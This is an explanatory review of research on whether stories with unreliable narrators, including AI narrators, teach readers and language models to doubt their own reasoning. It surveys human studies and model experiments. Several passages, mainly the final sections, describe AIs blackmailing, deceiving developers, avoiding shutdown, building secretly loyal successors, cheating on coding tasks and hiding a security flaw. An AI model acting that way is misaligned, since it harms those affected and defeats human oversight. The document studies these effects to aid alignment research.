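Some audiences miss the error because they share the speaker's opinions. The best-known evidence comes from the 1970s American television comedy *All in the Family*, in which Archie Bunker, a bigoted father, constantly argues with his liberal son-in-law, Mike. The producer, Norman Lear, meant the show to ridicule prejudice. For *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974), Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach surveyed 237 American adolescents and 130 Canadian adults about the show. Most enjoyed it, but they disagreed about whom it was mocking. More prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think Archie made better sense.

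Archie doesn't narrate the show, and Mike challenges his views from the outside. Prejudiced viewers could decide that Mike had lost the argument. Readers who think an AI was right could respond the same way to an engineer who explains its error.

On *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played something closer to an unreliable narrator, a pompous conservative commentator who spoke directly to the audience and believed every word he said. In an experiment reported in *The Irony of Satire* (Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam, 2009), 332 people watched him and answered questions about what he really thought. Liberals tended to say that he was joking, while conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. Both groups found him equally funny, so their amusement did not show that they had understood the irony.

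Both results fit Nünning's argument that a reader who shares a narrator's values will see nothing wrong with the narrator. They show only a tendency, since plenty of conservatives presumably understood Colbert. Neither study shows that the programmes changed anyone's opinions. The 1974 study was a survey, and prejudiced people may have interpreted Archie in light of long-held views.

Politics may also be an unusually hard case, because viewers cared which side was being mocked. Few people care how a library should count complaints, so readers should be less likely to misread irony about that mistake. The blackmailing model's assumption about what its goal entitled it to do is more like a political opinion. A reader who shared it might enjoy the story, admire the narrator's determination and regard any objection as timid.

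### Whether readers would check their own reasoning

These researchers asked what readers felt about a character, whether they trusted or believed a speaker, and how well they recognised emotions a few minutes later. None of them measured self-suspicion, and none gave readers a new and persuasive argument after the story to see whether they checked it before acting. The first-person narrators also didn't look back and diagnose their own errors, whereas the speakers do in experiments with messages from people who changed their minds.

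The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Readers could receive one of the four versions of the library story or an unrelated story. Later, in what appeared to be a separate task, they could manage a clinic where reported infections had halved since it introduced a new form. They would have to decide whether to require the form everywhere, and could first take a minute to find out how many staff had stopped filling it in. The experiment would mainly measure how many readers checked. Half of the readers should get a case in which the obvious conclusion is correct and further evidence already supports it, to show whether a story simply makes people check everything.

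Such a study would need more readers than most of the experiments described here. If 30% of readers checked after one version and 40% after another, researchers would need about 360 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All five groups would require about 1,800 readers, or twice as many if half of each group gets the case in which the obvious conclusion is correct.

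## Experiments on learning from mistakes and from corrections

Mark Lynas, an environmental writer, helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops before he publicly changed his mind. In a 2013 speech to the Oxford Farming Conference, he described what he used to believe, why it was wrong and how he found out. He was, in effect, a retrospective narrator, and communication researchers later used his speech to test how well such accounts persuade. Education researchers have spent decades testing something closer to outside correction, using texts that present a common mistake with an explanation of why it is wrong. The main studies of each kind used different comparison groups, so their results are only indirect evidence of which approach teaches more.

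### A campaigner who changed his mind

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), showed 727 American adults one of three videos cut from Lynas's speech. In the plain 90-second video, he argued that GM crops need less insecticide, earn farmers in developing countries billions of dollars, are so popular that farmers pirate them, and are safer than conventionally bred crops. The short conversion video was about as long and made the same four points, but Lynas first gave his old belief on each point and called it a myth. In the long conversion video, which ran just over three minutes, he also explained what had changed his mind. He had been defending the science of climate change while dismissing the science of GM crops, and when he noticed the contradiction, he read the research.

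People who saw either conversion video rated the arguments 0.28 points stronger, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw the plain one. Seeing the arguments as stronger made their attitudes to GM crops more favourable by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Lyons and colleagues found almost no sign that admitting a mistake also won people over by making Lynas more credible. The conversion video with the longer explanation had the same estimated effects as the shorter one.

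The study has some weaknesses. Of the people who saw the plain video, 54% also said that Lynas had changed his mind, which weakens the comparison. The researchers asked about attitudes before arguments, so people may have rated the arguments higher because they already felt warmer towards GM crops. A more basic problem is that the conversion videos named and rejected four misconceptions, while the plain video did not. The study had no video of a lifelong supporter of GM crops rejecting the same misconceptions, so nobody can tell whether the benefit came from the rebuttal or from the person giving it.

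An older experiment varied the speaker instead. According to Lyons and colleagues, Levine and Valle found in 1975 that audiences for a message against alcohol rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller. This is closer to comparing an inside view with an outside one, but the finding is about how favourably audiences saw the speaker, not how much they learned.

The long video is still interesting because it describes a way to find inconsistencies in one's own thinking. Lynas noticed that he applied a standard in one debate and abandoned it in another, and viewers could have looked for similar contradictions in their own opinions. The extra two minutes may have taught some viewers to do this, but the experiment could not have detected it because the researchers measured only what people thought about GM crops.

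### Texts that name the mistake

A refutation text states a belief that its readers probably hold, tells them it is wrong and explains what is right. For example, it might say that many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, then reject that idea and explain that the seasons result from the tilt of the Earth's axis. Experiments usually compare such a text with one that explains the tilt without mentioning the misconception.

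*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. On tests taken after reading, refutation texts improved accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations more than other texts did, so the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of the comparison group. The results varied widely, and the researchers estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. If effects follow a bell curve, the refutation text would do worse than the other text in roughly one setting out of five. The researchers examined 26 features of the texts, readers and studies, but none explained the variation.

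One theory is that refutation texts work because readers have the old idea and the new one in mind together and notice that they conflict. Danielson and colleagues report that backfire effects appear to be rare and small, although critics have worried that repeating a false belief would make it more familiar and therefore more convincing. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to put bad reasoning into a story, but a refutation text usually states the misconception briefly and rejects it at once, while a narrator who argues for a mistake over ten pages gives it far more support.

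Refutation texts changed beliefs more reliably than attitudes. In the seven studies that measured attitudes, the average effect was 0.08, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect in the Lynas experiment was larger, at a fifth of a standard deviation, but the comparison does not show that the insider was more persuasive. The uncertainty around the 0.08 extends up to 0.28, and the Lynas scale mixed beliefs about safety with opinions about labelling and bans.

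Story-like writing made no detectable difference either. A computer program scored how closely each text resembled a familiar story, but that score is a poor guide to whether a narrator describes an error from the inside. In any case, a retrospective narrator can include every part of a refutation text, while an unaware narrator supplies only the misconception.

Evidence on corrections of misinformation is more disputed. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín of 75 studies of science-related misinformation found an average effect of only 0.11, not clearly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Part of the dispute is over whether to combine two kinds of comparison. Some experiments compare people who received a correction with people who saw only the misinformation, to test whether the correction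 helped. Others compare corrected participants with people who never saw the misinformation, to measure how much of the false belief remains. Chan and Albarracín defend combining the two, with a statistical adjustment, in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

The two comparisons answer different questions about a story. A correction could undo most of the harm done by a persuasive bad argument and still leave readers slightly worse off than if they had never read the argument. A test of the library story should therefore include readers of an unrelated story, because without them researchers might recommend a story that does harm.

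### Mistakes as training material

*Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) compared two kinds of training for 59 experienced firefighters who were preparing to command at incidents. One used stories of errors that had severe consequences, and the other used stories of success, all based on real events. The study varied which events the stories described, so it cannot settle whether a commander's own account teaches more than an investigator's report. Developers of AI systems also face the question of whether to train on stories of error or success. In these terms, the stories about AIs that Kutasov and colleagues used at Anthropic are success stories, and a story with an unreliable AI narrator would be an error story.

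What trainees take away from a story also matters. *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training* (Neal, Godley and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes learning a rule from learning exemplars, which are particular cases to compare with new ones. A reader who learned the library story as an exemplar might remember it when another library reported fewer complaints, while one who learned a rule might always divide complaints by bookings, including at a hotel.

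Neither reader has necessarily learned to question their own reasoning. The rule would not have helped the hospital system, which had nothing to divide, and even in a library the reader has to think to use the rule.

One school exercise comes closer to practising self-suspicion. A teacher shows pupils a worked solution with a mistake in it and asks them to explain what went wrong. Suppose the solution adds the tops and bottoms of two fractions and concludes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Pupils who know the correct method can point out that the fractions need a common denominator. Pupils who have forgotten it can still notice that 2/5 is less than 1/2, which is impossible after adding 1/3. The second check is valuable because it works on many wrong answers, including the pupils' own.

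The worked solution resembles an unaware narrator because it presents faulty steps as if they were correct, and the pupil has to supply the correction. However, the teacher has already told the pupils that there is a mistake, so they practise finding an error but not suspecting one. In ordinary life, nobody tells them which solutions are wrong. A teacher could train suspicion by mixing correct and incorrect solutions without labelling them. Pupils would then have to decide when to look harder, and they would also learn the drawbacks of doubting a correct answer.

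### Why people exempt themselves

Knowing about a bias doesn't stop people from thinking that others are more prone to it. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75. The students might really have been less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students also rated themselves as less susceptible, but by a smaller margin.

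In another experiment, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and predicted how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said their ratings were too favourable. Most of the others called their ratings accurate, and some called them too modest.

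If these 91 students were typical of Stanford, only about half of them, or 45, could truthfully claim to be above the middle. Sixty stood by better-than-average ratings. Some of them were presumably right, but at least 15 or so were wrong.

This result is evidence against the idea that sharing a narrator's mistake will automatically make readers humble. The students had just made the error themselves, which is more than a writer can usually get readers to do. They then read a clear description that presented the error as normal and forgivable, and most still didn't think it applied to them. The error in the library story is harder to deny, because the bookings figures disprove it. A writer who wants readers to share a mistake should therefore choose one that the story can prove wrong.

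Even proof of an error may not keep people from repeating it. People usually admit to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long their work will take, because a missed deadline is hard to argue with. But Pronin and colleagues remark that, in their own experience, admitting it afterwards doesn't stop it from happening again. Although this is only a wry observation about academics and their manuscripts, it describes a real gap between admitting an error and catching the next one.

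To test how people judge each other, the researchers also gave pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence. One student in each pair received a high score and the other a low one, regardless of their answers. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid than their partner did. Each student then saw both students' scores and opinions. In those 15 pairs, students thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion more (4.30 on a seven-point scale) than their own score had influenced their own opinion (3.57). The difference was modest, and it wasn't statistically significant on a second question, about "self-protective" tendencies.

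The central finding has been replicated. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the surveys and the better-than-average experiment with students in Hong Kong and larger American samples recruited online. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation on average. Of 621 Americans who read about the better-than-average effect, only 18% admitted rating themselves too favourably. The Hong Kong students also showed the blind spot, even though they were already familiar with research on biased judgement.

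The original study found no such gap for shortcomings that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination. With more participants, Chandrashekar and colleagues did find one, though it was only about a third as large. Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* cites studies in which forensic experts regarded bias as a problem among other forensic experts but saw much less of it in their own work.

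Pronin and colleagues argue that people don't notice a bias while it is affecting them. Their conclusions seem to them to follow from the facts, so when someone disagrees, they look for a bias in the other person. If this is right, telling readers to ask themselves whether they are biased won't help much, because they will look inward and find nothing wrong. A better instruction would be tied to something they can observe. For example, the library system could always check the number of bookings when complaints fall sharply, however confident it is.

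### Wiser about other people's problems

People may also reason better about a problem when it belongs to someone else. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this tendency after the biblical king who advised others wisely but mismanaged his own life. They asked 104 students in romantic relationships to imagine either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a close friend's partner had. The students then answered questions about the situation, and they scored higher for wise reasoning if they wanted more information, considered other people's perspectives, looked for a compromise and imagined several ways events might unfold.

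Students who thought about the friend scored much higher. Whether the problem was their own or a friend's accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. In a second experiment, with 120 students, the researchers told some to think about the situation using "I" and "me", and others to use names and third-person pronouns. A student called Anna, for instance, might ask herself, "Why is Anna feeling this way?" Students who took this distanced view of their own problem reasoned more wisely than those who used "I", and did not differ significantly from students who were thinking about a friend. A third experiment found the same pattern in adults aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, so the older adults' extra decades of experience had not removed it.

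Wanting more information and imagining other outcomes are close to self-suspicion, but the experiments measured them with questions about an imagined betrayal, and participants never had to decide whether to act on a persuasive argument. Whether seeking a compromise is wiser for a person whose partner has cheated is also debatable. Someone who thinks about a friend's relationship may simply care less about the outcome.

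Later studies give some support to the finding. In a 2021 training study by Grossmann and other colleagues, people practised reflecting on their daily conflicts in the third person and became better at this kind of reasoning. *New study examines the psychological mechanisms underlying Solomon's paradox* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) reports research that attributes the gap to differences in positive emotion and in how far people see beyond themselves.

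However, a related theory, construal level theory, has replicated poorly. It holds that distance of any kind, such as in time or space, makes people think more abstractly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies of the theory with 6,513 participants in all, and 19 failed to replicate. The audit did not test Grossmann and Kross's experiments, but those also concern psychological distance and had fairly small samples, so their effects may be smaller than they first appeared.

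The students benefited from changing how they talked to themselves about their own problem, but the distanced view made no significant difference when they were thinking about a friend's. Readers of a story are already thinking about someone else's problem, whichever pronoun the narrator uses, and the experiments on first-person and third-person fiction found that changing the pronoun had little effect. The students' results therefore don't show that writers should tell stories about AI errors in the third person.

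### Whose mistake the reader learns about

These findings suggest why a correction from someone else might not teach readers to suspect their own reasoning. An engineer who reports that the booking system ignored the number of bookings invites readers to judge that system. Because people are good at seeing other people's errors, readers are likely to judge it well and then treat the mistake as a fault in one piece of software.

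But an outside correction can also be about the reader. A refutation text, unlike most incident reports, addresses a belief that its readers probably hold. The head librarian could write, "Most people who see complaints fall from 40 to 12 conclude that users are happier, and you may have just done the same." Some readers would deny it, as most of the Stanford students did. The librarian could make denial harder by asking readers to write down their conclusion before they see the bookings.

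A different weakness of the inside view is that it can make an error understandable without giving readers a way to detect it. Readers who feel that anyone would have made the same mistake may excuse it, as they tend to excuse fallible narrators, and see no reason to act differently themselves.

The Lynas experiment can't show how serious this danger is, because Lynas stated his old beliefs quickly and called them myths, without trying to make them persuasive. His fuller account of how he changed his mind was no more persuasive than the short one. Explicit correction has better evidence as a way to teach a particular fact.

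Teaching people to check themselves is a different task, and here a first-person narrator could offer something that an incident report usually lacks. The narrator can show the distanced view in use at the moment when it matters. Just before recommending its rule to the other branches, the booking system might write:

> If another branch had sent me these figures and said its users were content, I would have asked how many people still came, but I had not asked that about my own.

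The system can do this without feeling biased. It imagines that someone else made its argument, then judges the argument by the standard it would apply to that person, much as Lynas compared his views on GM crops with his views on the climate. Readers could try the same thing with an argument about hospitals or blackmail.

One such story might still teach only a lesson about libraries. A set of stories would be more likely to teach the habit of checking if their errors varied so much that no rule about complaints or drug cabinets could catch them all. The habit would then be the main thing the stories had in common. In some stories, the narrator should check its reasoning and find it sound. Otherwise readers could learn that the narrator is always wrong, which would make them suspicious of narrators but no more careful about their own reasoning.

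## How well language models detect unreliable narrators and their own errors

A story with an unreliable narrator can teach a language model the author's lesson only if the model can tell that the narrator is wrong. Researchers have tested related abilities by giving trained models a text and asking questions about it. Many of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, but a few 2026 studies show what has changed.

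### A test built from novels, blogs, forum posts and reviews

In *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) introduced TUNa, which appears to be the first collection of texts for testing whether a computer can identify unreliable narrators. It contains 817 first-person texts in English: 499 excerpts from fiction in Project Gutenberg, 106 blog posts, 100 hotel reviews and 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The longest text is roughly 800 words. The hotel reviews came from a collection for detecting fake reviews, but the researchers kept only the genuine ones because they wanted narrators who are mistaken rather than lying.

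Ten people with university training in English literature labelled the texts. At least two read each one, taking about five minutes, and discussed any disagreements. Even before discussion they agreed fairly well, scoring between 0.71 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The labels adapt Hansen's classification of unreliable narrators. The table shows what the annotators looked for and the best F1 score, out of 100, that any language model achieved, averaged over the four kinds of text. A model scores well if it finds most of the texts that deserve a label and seldom gives the label to others. Rare labels count as much as common ones. The figures for random guessing are estimates from the label counts.

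| Form of unreliability | What the annotators looked for | Best score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intranarrational | Verbal tics, such as hedging, digressions, a defensive tone or an admission of fault | 64 | 47 |
| Internarrational | Another character who contradicts the narrator, or a narrator who recalls an unreliable past self and hasn't changed | 36 | 26 |
| Intertextual | A familiar type: the naïf, the madman, the rogue or the clown | 31 | 18 |

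Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored best on verbal tics and character types when given one example of each label. Phi-3 medium, a smaller model, did best on the internarrational labels after training on the fiction. OpenAI's o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the study (one that works through a problem at length before answering), scored between 42 and 44 on verbal tics, which is worse than guessing.

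Training on labelled fiction sometimes helped. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on easy excerpts before hard ones, its score for verbal tics rose from 49 to 57. But sometimes a model learned little more than to give the most common answer. After ordinary training on the fiction, another small model, Mistral 7B, got almost exactly the internarrational scores that a program would get by answering "neither" every time. BERT, an older and much smaller model used as a baseline, showed the same pattern on the character types.

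Models did better on fiction than on other texts in some tests but not in others, even though novelists plant clues on purpose and the models were probably trained on many of these books. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on fiction, was better at identifying character types in fiction (27) than in the other texts (13 to 20), perhaps because the types come from novels, but it was better at finding verbal tics in hotel reviews (67) than in fiction (59). Llama 3.3 70B, given one example per label, identified character types more accurately in blog posts than in fiction.

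More seriously, the labels don't suit sincere AI narrators. Admitting a mistake counts as a verbal tic, so the retrospective narrator of the library story would be labeled unreliable for explaining what it failed to ask. The unaware narrator, who states flatly that users are content, would probably count as reliable. So a model could score 100 on verbal tics and still believe any narrator who sounded sure.

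The "naïf" label comes closest to what a training story needs. The annotators gave it to Huckleberry Finn when he feels he has done wrong by not handing over Jim, who is escaping slavery. But they labeled a blogger grieving for a dying grandfather a "madman" because the post was so emotional. Some of the models' low scores may reflect reasonable disagreement with labels like this.

Nobody appears to have published TUNa scores for models released in 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, so these results are weak evidence about what current models can recognise.

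### Contradictions within a story

Readers often catch an unreliable narrator by noticing that its actions don't match what it has said about itself. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues tested a simpler version of this skill in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, using pairs of coherent and incoherent stories. In an incoherent story, for example, a vegetarian named Mary later orders a cheeseburger.

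The models' internal activity reliably distinguished incoherent events from coherent ones, but the difference disappeared by the end of the story. When the researchers asked the models to rate each story's coherence, the ratings didn't satisfactorily separate coherent stories from incoherent ones. The reasoning models had the same problem. Models were also more sensitive to an event that didn't fit its setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to a character who acted against an established trait.

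Traits matter more for unreliable narration. For example, the hospital system might say early on that it always consults staff before acting, then lock the drug cabinet a page later without asking anyone. Locking a drug cabinet isn't odd in itself, so readers will notice the contradiction only if they remember how the narrator described its own character.

### Siding with the person who tells the story

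A reader often has only the narrator's account and must decide how much of it to accept. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has become cold for no stated reason. Half were in the first person and half in the third. In March 2025 they sent each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash.

Models adopted the teller's interpretation and made it more definite in 13 of the 36 first-person cases (36%) and 7 of the 36 third-person cases (19%). They replaced the teller's interpretation with a different, equally confident one in three first-person cases and six third-person cases. Only 9 of the 72 responses left the question properly open.

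This sample is too small to show that the first person caused the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 13 against 7 more than one time in ten. That calculation treats the responses as independent, although three models answered each prompt. One researcher coded all the responses. The prompts' wording may also have affected the results. One first-person prompt ends by asking "Am I overthinking this?", while a comparable third-person prompt asks what might be going on.

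Larger studies have used posts from the same Reddit forum as TUNa. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 posts to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. Retelling the same events in a plainer first-person voice or in the third person altered 24.3%. Models sometimes changed their verdicts even when the post stayed the same, but far too rarely to explain the 24.3%.

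However, when the researchers added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models often blamed the narrator more, as a suspicious human reader might. But the models also blamed narrators more when they admitted to having reacted badly before, so being candid could count against a narrator.

Newer models seem less biased overall towards the teller. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) took posts whose top-ranked comment blamed the poster, and compared models' verdicts on the original with their verdicts on a neutral third-person version. A model scored 1 for a post if it blamed the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed the poster less, and 0.5 if the verdict was the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not favour the teller overall. Llama 4 Scout, an older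 open-weight model, averaged 0.56.

A model could average 0.5 even if its verdict changed on every post, as long as half the changes favoured the poster and half didn't. Current models could therefore be free of the bias and still give verdicts that depend as much on how a story is told as those of the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested.

The bias also returned easily. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to show more willingness to engage with the poster's point of view, its score on a sample of 200 posts rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Asking the model to reach its verdict first and then soften the wording made its replies more receptive without bringing back the bias. A developer who uses a model to check training stories could similarly have it list what the narrator overlooked before it writes anything sympathetic about them.

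### Judging a character or being one

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) varied the position from which the model had to answer, rather than how the story was told, as in the Reddit studies. It contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas, such as a doctor deciding which patient receives a kidney, each with several descriptions of a character's values. The model had to judge whether the character would find a particular action acceptable. Models were significantly less accurate when the question was framed in the first person than when they answered as a third party.

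Lee and colleagues connect this comparison with Grossmann and Kross's work on self-distancing, in which students reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship than about their own. But *CLASH* counts an answer as correct if it follows the character's values, whatever they are, so a model could score perfectly by agreeing that a character who puts its mission first would accept blackmail. The result suggests that models represent another mind more accurately from the outside, but it doesn't show that they are better at noticing when that mind is wrong.

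The same tests included characters who change their minds, as a retrospective narrator does. Some characters first favoured one side of a dilemma and later gave both sides equal weight. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 43 percentage points lower for the character's current view than for the earlier one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 60%. Part of the drop may come from the format, because the right answer for the current view was "ambiguous", which GPT-5 rarely chose even for characters who had given both sides equal weight from the start. But some of the reasoning in failed answers stayed too close to the character's earlier position, and a model that reads a retrospective story this way would identify the narrator's earlier mistake more reliably than the later correction.

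Two later studies suggest that first-person framing still affects how models behave. *ABHBench* (2026) cast models as an android deciding whether to shoot, then had them consider the same situations as outside observers. Some models' decisions changed, and the study concludes that third-person results "cannot stand in for first-person behavior". In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), models read dark narratives, including accounts of homicide, before answering moral questions. Their accuracy fell further after first-person narratives than after third-person descriptions of the same content, and the fall was largest when the questions concerned the same subject as the story.

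In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, reading the narratives was enough to move the models' judgement towards the narrator's, even without training on them. This is a worrying sign for stories with unaware narrators. But accounts of killing are an extreme case, and the effect might be smaller for a story that gives readers clear reasons to reject the narrator's view.

### The same error in someone else's message

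A model that can find a mistake in another speaker's reasoning may still miss it in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors in two positions. If the question were 1 + 1, Tsui would create an internal error by starting the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and letting the model continue. For an external error, the user's message would contain the question and the wrong answer. If a model corrects only the external error, it evidently knows enough to correct the internal one too.

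Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error ÷ accuracy after an external error).

If a model recovers from 80% of external errors and 20% of internal ones, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A model that recovers from both at the same rate has a blind spot of zero.

The errors came from three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level word problems with mistakes inserted by another model, and 448 harder problems with language models' own mistakes. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In tests outside mathematics, such as logic and keeping track of objects, it averaged 62.8%.

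When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 57% of errors in its own output without the word and 90% with it. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, recovered from 91% without the added word. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data, because ordinary examples of good answers rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it.

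The gap between how well models correct a user's errors and how well they correct their own resembles the human bias blind spot, but it seems to depend on a superficial feature, whose turn contains the error. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that differed depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting that pattern towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, even though the text was unchanged.

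Tsui inserted most of the mistakes behind the 64.5% figure into the models' responses, so the figure does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected when the same errors came from the user. They probably could not have caught some of the others, whether the errors appeared as their own or the user's.

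It is also unclear how much adding "Wait" helps on problems without a definite answer. Tsui added the word where there was certain to be an error, but a system in use would also have to pause after sound conclusions, and might abandon some of them. Pausing also helps only if the model then checks the right thing. The library system could stop after "Our users are content" and confirm that 12 complaints are fewer than 40, without checking whether fewer complaints mean that users are content.

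Lee and colleagues found that in moral dilemmas, reasoning that reached a correct answer contained less checking than reasoning that failed. This may be only because harder dilemmas prompt more checking, but the finding doesn't support the idea that checking, which works for arithmetic, will also work for evaluating an argument for blackmail.

### Recognising an error and learning from it

In all these tests, the model's parameters stay fixed while it reads a text and answers a question. Training would change the parameters, so a model that labels every narrator in TUNa correctly could still become more likely to write confident conclusions like theirs after training on the same texts.

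A model that scores poorly might still learn something useful from training. The models that De Langis and colleagues studied registered incoherent events internally but failed to report them when asked at the end. Training adjusts a model's predictions for every word of a story, so it might use a signal that has faded by the last line, though whether it does is unknown.

In Tsui's experiments, many models could correct an incorrect sentence in a user's message but continued from the same sentence in their own reply, even with no training between the two tests. The results for reasoning models suggest that this gap between recognising an error and acting on it can close, at least where answers are easy to verify.

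An experiment with unreliable AI narrators would need to measure how well the model detects narrators' errors and its own, both before and after training. Researchers could ask the model what a narrator had overlooked, and separately give it a task in which its own reasoning is likely to lead to a similar mistake, without hinting that anything is wrong. If only its answers about narrators improved, the stories would have made the model better at finding flaws in narrators' reasoning but no better at catching its own.

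## Experiments that train language models on stories and reflections

Several research teams have trained models on stories or commentary and then measured the models' behavior, which is a more direct test than asking a model about a narrator. None used narrators who reason sincerely to a wrong conclusion. But they varied things that the writer of any such story must decide, including whether the AI behaves well, whether readers see its thoughts, and who is speaking.

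### Documents about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave like the AIs described in their training data. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. One model trained on the full text, and another on a version with most mentions of AI removed. Each of the other two trained on the full text plus a different set of synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, AIs in high-stakes situations chose a safe action, while in the other they chose a misaligned one, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

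The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had generated matching documents for 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. They had generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook material. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

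| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions that no document matched. The documents about misaligned AIs had a much smaller effect. The model trained on them scored 51%, and random guessing would score 50%, so it seems to choose answers roughly at random rather than favor harmful ones. On the unmatched questions, it did no worse than the ordinary model.

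All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misaligned AIs was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. Developers can't rely on this effect, because other ways of adding the bad documents led to lasting increases in misalignment.

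News reports and film summaries usually describe an AI's choice from the outside, so a model can apparently learn from an AI's conduct without reading the AI's own account of it. But the test only measured whether a model picks the safer of two written answers, and a model that does so may still act badly when it has a task to do and no list of options.

### How far the effect extends

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on more realistic tasks. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about misaligned AIs, while a third copy skipped this step. They then trained all three to solve maths, coding and reasoning problems, partly through reinforcement learning,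 which rewards a model for successful answers. The researchers left out safety training so it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller and all three behaved much better than the original models. Reading about good rather than bad AIs made little difference in most of the chat tests. However, the copy that had read about good AIs did better on a blackmail test, and the one that had read about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither set. When the models worked as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems, their average scores did not differ significantly.

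OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document may simply have made questions of AI conduct more salient to the model. If so, a story about an AI that goes wrong could help even though its main character sets a bad example. But their sample of a bad document is a news feature about an AI that keeps quiet about a security flaw, and the feature also discusses what the case means for designing safer systems. A story told by an unaware narrator would contain no such discussion, so the result may not apply to it.

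The study also used only about 340 million tokens of documents, roughly a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used for each of their models. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been too little, and that documents might have more influence if they were introduced earlier in training.

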